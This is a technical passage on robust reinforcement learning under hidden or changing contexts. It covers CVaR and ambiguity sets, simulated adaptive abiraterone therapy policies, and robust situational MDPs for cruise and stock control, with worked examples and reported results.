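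In the example of the action worth 5, the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, so $\sigma = 5$ if all the observations concern this action. If we ignore the discount, the margin at $\alpha = 0.05$ is $2.06 \times 5/\sqrt{100} = 1.03$ after 100 observations and 0.10 after 10,000. The CVaR value averages 3.97 and 4.90 in these two cases, compared with 3.45 and 4.85 from the classical ball.

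However, the CVaR value is not a lower bound for every dataset. The random error in the estimate shrinks at the same rate as the margin, so the chance of overestimating does not go to zero as data accumulate. For a single step, that chance settles at about 2% with $\alpha = 0.05$, 8% with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 21% with $\alpha = 0.5$. Overestimates are rarer in longer tasks, because the margins at different states add up while the independent errors partly cancel.

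Wang and Zhou also use this property in an agent that learns as it acts, updating its posterior and re-solving the Bayesian risk MDP. They prove that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss compared with the best policy tends to zero. But the margin shrinks only if observations keep arriving for the relevant action in every state.

### One context in every state

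When the context is unknown, rectangular sets let the adversary combine parts of different contexts, even though a real task has only one. The resulting loss in performance can be large.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross two bridges and earns 10 points if it gets across both. Exactly one of the bridges is icy. The robot always gets across a dry bridge and gets across an icy one half the time. The context is which bridge is icy. Crossing is worth 5 points on average in either context, and a safe detour is worth 4. The rectangular adversary makes both bridges icy, which lowers the value of crossing to 2.5, so the robust robot takes the detour. With five bridges, one of them icy, crossing would still be worth 5, but its value in the rectangular worst case would be about 0.3.

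Lobo and colleagues' second algorithm has this problem because its adversary may use a different blend of the posterior models in each state. They prove that the worst case is never higher than it would be with one blend for all states, and they bound the difference. The difference is zero if the models rank in the same order in every state. For example, if rain makes both bridges slippery, rain is the worst context at each bridge, and the rectangular adversary gains nothing by changing the blend between them. The difference is greatest when different contexts are bad in different states.

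Blending models can also make a policy look too good. If the two contexts are equally likely, the average model gives each bridge a 75% chance of a safe crossing. Crossing both is then worth 5.6 points, but in either real context it is worth 5. The error comes from treating the ice as a fresh coin toss at each bridge. Lobo and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual returns in random MDPs with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions. Planning with the observed frequencies gave predictions that were clearly too high on average, and planning with the average posterior model reduced the error only slightly. Averaging the returns of whole episodes, each under a single model, removed it. (A Bayesian risk MDP also draws a new model from the posterior at every step, so it mixes contexts in the same way, as GDR-MDP's adversary does with groups.)

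Pooling data from several arms causes a different error, because the classical radius assumes that all the observations come from the same transition probabilities. Suppose that half of the recorded arms are strong and half are weak and that, as before, strong arms make long movements 90% of the time and weak arms 20%. After 10,000 movements, the 95% set for the probability of a long movement runs from about 0.54 to 0.56, a range that contains neither arm's probability. More data make the set smaller but don't bring it closer to the probability for the arm in use, so the engineer has to separate the records by context or model the context.

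Linking the states in the uncertainty set would prevent the adversary from mixing contexts but would make the problem much harder. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* notes that with a general set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. It also cites a recent result that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow dynamic programming whatever the rewards are. Two partial remedies are $k$-rectangular sets, which can link the transitions of different states, and factor models, which match a hidden context more closely because a few underlying quantities determine all the transition probabilities.

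### CVaR inside an ambiguity set

One can also use CVaR and an ambiguity set together, by taking the worst CVaR over a set $\mathcal{B}$ of beliefs:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{b' \in \mathcal{B}}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(\pi;c)\big), \qquad c \sim b' .$$

The effect of the ambiguity set depends on its shape. Suppose that $\mathcal{B}$ contains all beliefs that multiply each context's probability by at most $K$. CVaR allows a further factor of $1/\alpha$, so the combined limit is $K/\alpha$. Adding this set is therefore equivalent to using ordinary CVaR with $\alpha$ lowered to $\alpha/K$.

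*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) claims the same equivalence for an MDP in which each transition probability may be up to $K$ times too low. In its grid-world example, a level of 0.48 with $K = 2$ becomes a level of 0.24. The equivalence holds for a single step but not in general, because the factors multiply along a run. If a loss requires two accidents in a row, each with probability 0.25, then doubling both probabilities raises the chance of the loss from 0.0625 to 0.25. With $\alpha = 1$, the supposedly equivalent CVaR at level 0.5 raises it only to 0.125. Ni and Lai also let $K$ depend on the state and action, which no single level of $\alpha$ can reproduce. Varying $K$ in this way could suit an agent with much more data about some actions than about others.

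A total-variation ball adds more, because it can include contexts that have zero probability under the belief. With the earlier belief of (0.7, 0.3, 0), policy A was always best under CVaR alone, and B became better under the ball alone only at a radius of 0.16. With both and $\alpha = 0.2$, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ gives the third context a probability of $\varepsilon$, which CVaR multiplies by five. A scores $8 - 90\varepsilon$ and B scores $7 - 25\varepsilon$, so B is already better at a radius of 0.0154, and C becomes best at 0.12.

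This sensitivity makes it important to choose the radius carefully. Suppose the belief came from 10,000 past episodes in which the third context never occurred. The classical formula would then give a total-variation radius of 0.0155, just large enough to make the agent choose B. But a context with a probability of 0.0003 would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 episodes, so the formula allows the third context about 50 times as much probability as these data support. With a bound designed for this one context, the agent would still choose A.

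## Hidden or changing contexts in cancer treatment, stock control and driving

The cancer study by Xie, Wang and colleagues uses the records of 32 patients, which are far too few to set a radius from counts as in the last section. The study instead uses a tumour growth model that other researchers had already fitted to these records. It trains a policy on about a million simulated patients and lets an adversary alter the model's most uncertain parameters.

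### A tumour as a hidden context

Abiraterone treats advanced prostate cancer by holding back cells that depend on testosterone. Some cells do not depend on it, and these resistant cells take over the tumour once continuous treatment has removed their competitors. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug early enough for sensitive cells to recover and keep the resistant ones in check. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors followed a rule called AT50, pausing abiraterone when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its starting value and resuming it when PSA returned to that starting value. The median time until the cancer progressed was more than twice as long as in patients treated continuously over the same period.

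The model describes the number of sensitive cells $S$ and resistant cells $R$, with $u=1$ on treatment and $u=0$ off it:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = r_S S\Big(1-\frac{S+R}{K(1-0.95u)}\Big), \qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau} = r_R R\Big(1-\frac{\omega S+R}{K}\Big) .$$

$K$ is the largest number of cells the body can support, and $\omega$ measures how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones. With the fitted value $\omega=6$, resistant cells shrink only while $6S+R$ exceeds $K$, so sensitive cells must number about a sixth of $K$ to keep a small resistant population from growing. Treatment pushes sensitive cells towards 5% of $K$, and at that level a small resistant population grows at 70% of its maximum rate.

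The context consists of the initial number of each kind of cell, $\omega$, and a factor that scales both growth rates. Once the context is known, nothing in the model is random, so all the uncertainty about a patient is epistemic. RAMCP's simulated patients, by contrast, responded with some noise. The clinician decides whether to treat in each 28-day month, for up to 65 months. The policy earns one point for each month until the tumour is 20% larger than at the start. For safety, every policy must treat in the first month and whenever PSA is back at its starting value.

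The policy receives the logarithm of PSA relative to its starting value, the previous treatment decision, the elapsed time, the fraction of months treated, the time since treatment last changed, and whether the safety rule requires treatment now. It does not receive the cell counts. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier visits. The compulsory first month of treatment gives useful evidence about the tumour's makeup, because a mostly sensitive tumour shrinks a lot and a mostly resistant one hardly shrinks at all.

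### Noisy measurements and altered tumours

Xie, Wang and colleagues train one robust version of the policy with random errors in the PSA readings. Each reading has an independent error of up to 0.2 on the log scale, so it can be up to 18% too low or 22% too high. The objective is still an average, and no adversary chooses the errors.

The other version does have an adversary. Before training, Xie, Wang and colleagues draw 32 pairs of multipliers for $\omega$ and the growth factor. The resulting values of $\omega$ can range from about 2 to 18. Each month, the adversary picks the probabilities of the 32 pairs from the set

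$$\Big\{ (1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac{1}{32}\mathbf{1} + \varepsilon q \;:\; q \text{ is any distribution over the pairs} \Big\} .$$

This is Huber contamination of a uniform distribution. The adversary controls the tumour's dynamics in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of months on average, and in the other months a pair is drawn uniformly at random.

Because the adversary moves every month, competition between a patient's cells can be strong in March and weak in April. Lobo and colleagues note that such a formulation can sometimes be read as assuming that the true model changes randomly at every step. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust* (2023) points out that requiring the adversary to keep its choice fixed instead assumes that the real environment is an MDP with constant but unknown probabilities. Monthly changes suit a tumour that evolves during treatment better than they suit an error in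 estimating $\omega$, since that error would stay the same all year and the policy could learn from it.

### How many simulated patients are enough

A policy that does well on $N$ sampled patients might do worse on the population $D$ they came from. Theorem 2.1 of Xie, Wang and colleagues bounds the loss for the ordinary average objective. Suppose that the states, observations and actions are finite and each reward lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the best average on the sample falls short of the best possible population average by at most

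$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{N}}\Big(1+\sqrt{2m\ln(1+8T\sqrt{N})+2\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\,\Big), \qquad m = |\mathcal{H}|\,(|\mathcal{A}|-1) .$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible histories and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so $m$ is the number of free probabilities in a policy.

The proof covers the space of policies with a finite grid, applies Hoeffding's inequality to each policy on the grid, and adds up the probabilities of failure. A policy can act differently after every history, so the logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to $|\mathcal{H}|$, which grows exponentially with the horizon. If PSA takes ten levels and there are two actions, each extra month multiplies the number of full-length histories by 20. With a million patients and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.9 months for a three-month horizon, but 5.3 months for a four-month horizon, which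 is uninformative because it exceeds the horizon itself. Over 65 months there are about $2\times10^{84}$ histories.

Theorem 2.2 avoids this count by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes under every policy:

$$|J(\pi;c)-J(\pi;c')| \le L_T\,\lVert c-c'\rVert .$$

Each sampled patient can then represent all the patients nearby. Let $W_1$ be the minimum average distance that the population's probability must be moved to turn it into the sample. For all policies at once, the average return on the sample differs from that on the population by at most $L_T W_1$. The loss is therefore at most $2L_T W_1$, regardless of the number of policies $|\mathcal{H}|$.

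What matters now is how well $N$ patients cover the space of contexts. For a context with $d$ numbers, $W_1$ shrinks roughly as $N^{-\min\{1/2,\,1/d\}}$. This patient has four, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many patients. The horizon still enters through $L_T$, but mildly. If the initial state, transitions and rewards change with the context at a rate of at most $L$, and observations depend on the context only through the state, then

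$$L_T = LT\Big(1+\frac{T+1}{2}\Big)$$

for rewards up to 1. This is $2{,}210L$ at $T=65$.

The tumour model does not satisfy the assumption. It has no randomness, so a deterministic policy's return from each patient is a whole number of months, which can change only in jumps. For example, a tumour at 119.9% of its original size adds another month to the return, but one at 120.1% does not. The condition on transitions also fails. Two patients with slightly different growth rates move to different states with certainty, so the total variation distance between their transition distributions is 1, however small the difference in growth rates.

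The second theorem shows how smoothness could help in general, but it does not cover the policies in the study. The first could apply only if the cell counts and PSA were rounded, and it would then require an impossibly large number of patients. Neither covers the version with an adversary. The evidence that the policies generalise comes from testing them on new simulated patients.

### Months without progression

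Xie, Wang and colleagues tested on 1,000 virtual patients, made by randomly varying the initial cell counts of the 32 fitted ones. All the policies in the table trained on patients from the same population. "Redrawn" means that the pair of multipliers is randomly redrawn each month, and the last two columns add an adversary trained against the policy being tested. The figures are mean months without progression, out of 65.

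| Policy | Fitted model | PSA errors | Redrawn, no adversary | Adversary, ε = 0.25 | Adversary, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| AT50 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary training | 50.4 | 33.0 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 |
| Trained with PSA errors | 45.9 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 18.8 |
| Trained against adversary, ε = 0.25 | 48.8 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 23.3 |

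In the fitted model, the ordinary policy gains almost 21 months over AT50 while treating in about the same share of months (30% against 29%). It switches treatment on and off more often, averaging 13 courses instead of six. It does worse than continuous treatment by more than three months in 0.2% of patients, compared with 28% under AT50.

Most of this advantage depends on what counts as progression. AT50 leaves a patient untreated at 95% of the original tumour size, and a tumour with room to grow can expand by up to 79% in the next 28 days, well past the limit. The study counts this as progression even though the drug might still shrink the tumour. Under a definition that counts only growth during treatment, AT50 reaches 52.6 months and the learned policy 53.8. A rule that treats only when the safety rule requires it also reaches 53.8. How much better the learned policy is than AT50 therefore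 depends partly on the clinical question of how dangerous a temporary enlargement is.

Errors in the PSA readings reduce the ordinary policy's months by a third. Training with these errors recovers most of the loss but loses 4.4 months when the readings are exact. Training against the adversary loses only 1.6 months in the fitted model and gains about 7.5 months when the tumour's parameters vary randomly or $\varepsilon$ is 0.25.

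It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the adversary. The ordinary policy in the table was trained only on $\omega = 6$, while the robust one was trained on 32 pairs. A policy trained on randomly redrawn pairs with no adversary would separate the two effects, but the smallest training radius was 0.1, so this was not tested. The three radii tested, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, gave results within two months of each other in every condition. This suggests that much of the gain came from varying the tumours during training, as with EPOpt's hopping robot.

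Xie, Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on 32 pairs of multipliers that were not used in training. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, the robust policy kept its full lead over the ordinary one, with 46.9 months against 39.3. At $\varepsilon=1$, its lead shrank from 5.8 months to 1.9. These scores are upper estimates of the true worst case, because the adversary is a trained network and may not find the worst choice.

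Xie, Wang and colleagues also trained on a broad population built without the 32 fitted patients, then tested on those patients. Ordinary training on this population gave 48.6 months, practically the same as training on variations of the 32 themselves (48.4). All 32 have the same $\omega$ and growth factor, which lie well inside the broad ranges, so this doesn't test how the policy handles unfamiliar patients. In the harshest condition, with the adversary in full control of the training pairs, the policy trained only with PSA errors lasted 22.0 months, slightly longer than the best policy trained against the adversary (21.2).

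The study tested these policies only in simulation. Even the "fitted patients" are simulations that start from estimated cell counts, and only AT50 and continuous treatment have clinical data. The model assumes that sensitive and resistant cells produce equal amounts of PSA and that no new mechanism of resistance appears during treatment. It also leaves out side effects and missed visits. Multiplying two parameters does not test how well a policy works if one of these assumptions is wrong.

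### When the context moves by itself

A patient's initial tumour is a fixed context, but many other contexts change while the agent acts. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes the usual setting, which draws a context once per episode, from one in which the context changes according to a process $\Omega(c_{t+1}\mid c_t)$ that the agent's actions do not influence. For example, a shop's orders do not determine customer demand, and a driver does not control when the car ahead brakes.

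*Robust Situational Reinforcement Learning in Face of Context Disturbances* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies contexts of this kind, where the context $z$ is part of what the agent observes. For example, a cruise controller can measure the speed of the car ahead, so it has no hidden task to identify, but its model of how that speed will change may be wrong.

Their framework, the robust situational MDP, splits each transition into two parts. The agent's own state $s$ moves according to $P(s'\mid s,z,a)$, which the framework takes as correct. The context moves according to $\bar P(z'\mid z)$, which may suffer Huber contamination:

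$$\bar P'(\cdot\mid z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\bar P(\cdot\mid z) + \varepsilon\, U ,$$

where $U$ can be any distribution over contexts. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the car ahead behaves as the model predicts, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it may do anything at all.

The worst $U$ puts all its weight on one context, so the robust Bellman equation for this set is

$$Q(s,z,a) = r(s,z,a) + \gamma\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{s',z'}\,V(s',z') + \varepsilon \min_{z'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,V(s',z')\Big], \qquad V(s,z)=\max_a Q(s,z,a) .$$

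This example uses invented numbers, assumes equal immediate rewards and ignores the discount. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply in 1% of steps, and the values of the next situation are as follows.

| | Car ahead keeps its speed | Car ahead brakes | Ordinary value | Robust value, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 10 | −40 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Hang back | 8 | 6 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The ordinary agent follows closely. The robust agent hangs back once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.032.

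The usual robust Bellman operator, which *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) states in terms of costs, takes the worst case over distributions of the whole next state. If that state included the agent's own car, contamination would be much less useful, because the adversary could place the car in the worst situation on the road whatever the agent had just done. Both actions would then carry the same penalty, $0.04\times(-40)$, and following closely would still look better. In a continuing task, contaminating the whole state with an arbitrary distribution leads to the same policy as ordinary planning with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$, so the agent becomes more short-sighted but no more careful. Keeping $P$ intact avoids this because a car that hangs back still has room to stop.

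### Softening the minimum

The minimum is hard to compute at every update when there are many contexts or when the context is continuous, such as speed. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a softmin, which approaches the true minimum as a temperature $\tau$ falls to zero. A common form is a weighted average of the values $V$, with weights proportional to $e^{-V/\tau}$. It gives −39.7 for following closely at $\tau=10$ and −26.6 at $\tau=50$, where the exact minimum is −40. The higher temperature changes the decision at $\varepsilon=0.04$, since following closely then scores 8.1 and hanging back 7.9. A softmin of this form never falls below the minimum, so smoothing makes the agent less cautious than its stated $\varepsilon$ implies.

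The resulting algorithm, RS-SAC, is Soft Actor-Critic with this softened backup as the critic's target. Zhang and colleagues also argue theoretically that the softmin approximates the exact robust equation reasonably well.

### Robots behind a lead car

The cruise-control experiments use simulated running robots that follow a lead car, not cars on a road. At each step, the lead car's speed changes by a normally distributed amount. In a third task, a four-legged robot has to cross an area in which an obstacle's position is random. Zhang and colleagues train with one mean and spread for these random quantities, then change both for the tests. Zhang and colleagues report these average returns for RS-SAC, ordinary SAC and three other variants of SAC:

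| Task | RS-SAC | SAC | DR-SAC | PR-SAC | SC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah behind a lead car | 1622.8 | 1144.8 | 1251.6 | 1292.1 | 1474.8 |
| Hopper behind a lead car | 2044.8 | 1921.6 | 1894.3 | 1621.8 | 1989.2 |
| Ant crossing past an obstacle | 340.7 | 341.6 | 288.5 | 83.7 | 41.3 |

On the half-cheetah, the return is 42% above ordinary SAC's and 10% above the best rival's. On the hopper, it is less than 3% above the best rival's, and training runs of these methods often differ by more than that. On the ant, it is about the same as ordinary SAC's. The wrong kind of robustness can greatly reduce performance there, since two of the variants lost at least three quarters of the return.

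In stock control, the context is customer demand. RS-SAC performed about as well as the other methods on the training demand and better than them in testing.

Many of the robot tests fall outside the set that the guarantee covers. A distribution belongs to the set only if it keeps at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the original probability of every outcome. A normal distribution with a larger spread can satisfy this. If the spread grows by a quarter, the density at the centre falls by a fifth, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.2. But if the mean shifts, the ratio of the new density to the old one goes to zero in one tail, and no $\varepsilon$ below 1 is large enough. The good results on the half-cheetah are therefore partly due to generalisation beyond the guarantee, as with the moved obstacles in the experiment by Chow and colleagues.

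### Fixed and hidden, or moving and visible

The two cases protect against different mistakes. When its assumptions hold, the sample bound for the tumour policies applies to the average outcome for new patients from the same population as the training patients. A rare kind of patient can therefore do badly even when the bound holds, and simulating more patients will not help if the simulator's population excludes that kind.

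An exact solution to the robust situational MDP gives a lower bound on the expected return from whatever context the agent currently observes, provided that the distribution of the next context stays within the contamination set at every step. The method doesn't need a population of tasks, but the user has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the bound tolerates occasional shocks better than lasting change. With $\varepsilon=0.04$, a shop's bound allows for demand to collapse in one week out of 25. If demand halves for good, the old model is wrong every week, and the true distribution falls outside the set.

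Neither guarantee covers a context that is both hidden and changing, such as a tumour that acquires a new form of resistance in the second year. An agent then has to detect the change from its effects. *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier methods for inferring the context are slow and unstable after sudden changes. SIRSA's cheetah coped fairly well when Xie, Sodhani and colleagues replaced its context every 50 steps, though each new context came from a set that the agent already knew. The monthly adversary in the cancer study also simulates changing tumours, but its changes need not persist. The policy can learn about a change that lasts, and how much this helps depends on how many months remain.
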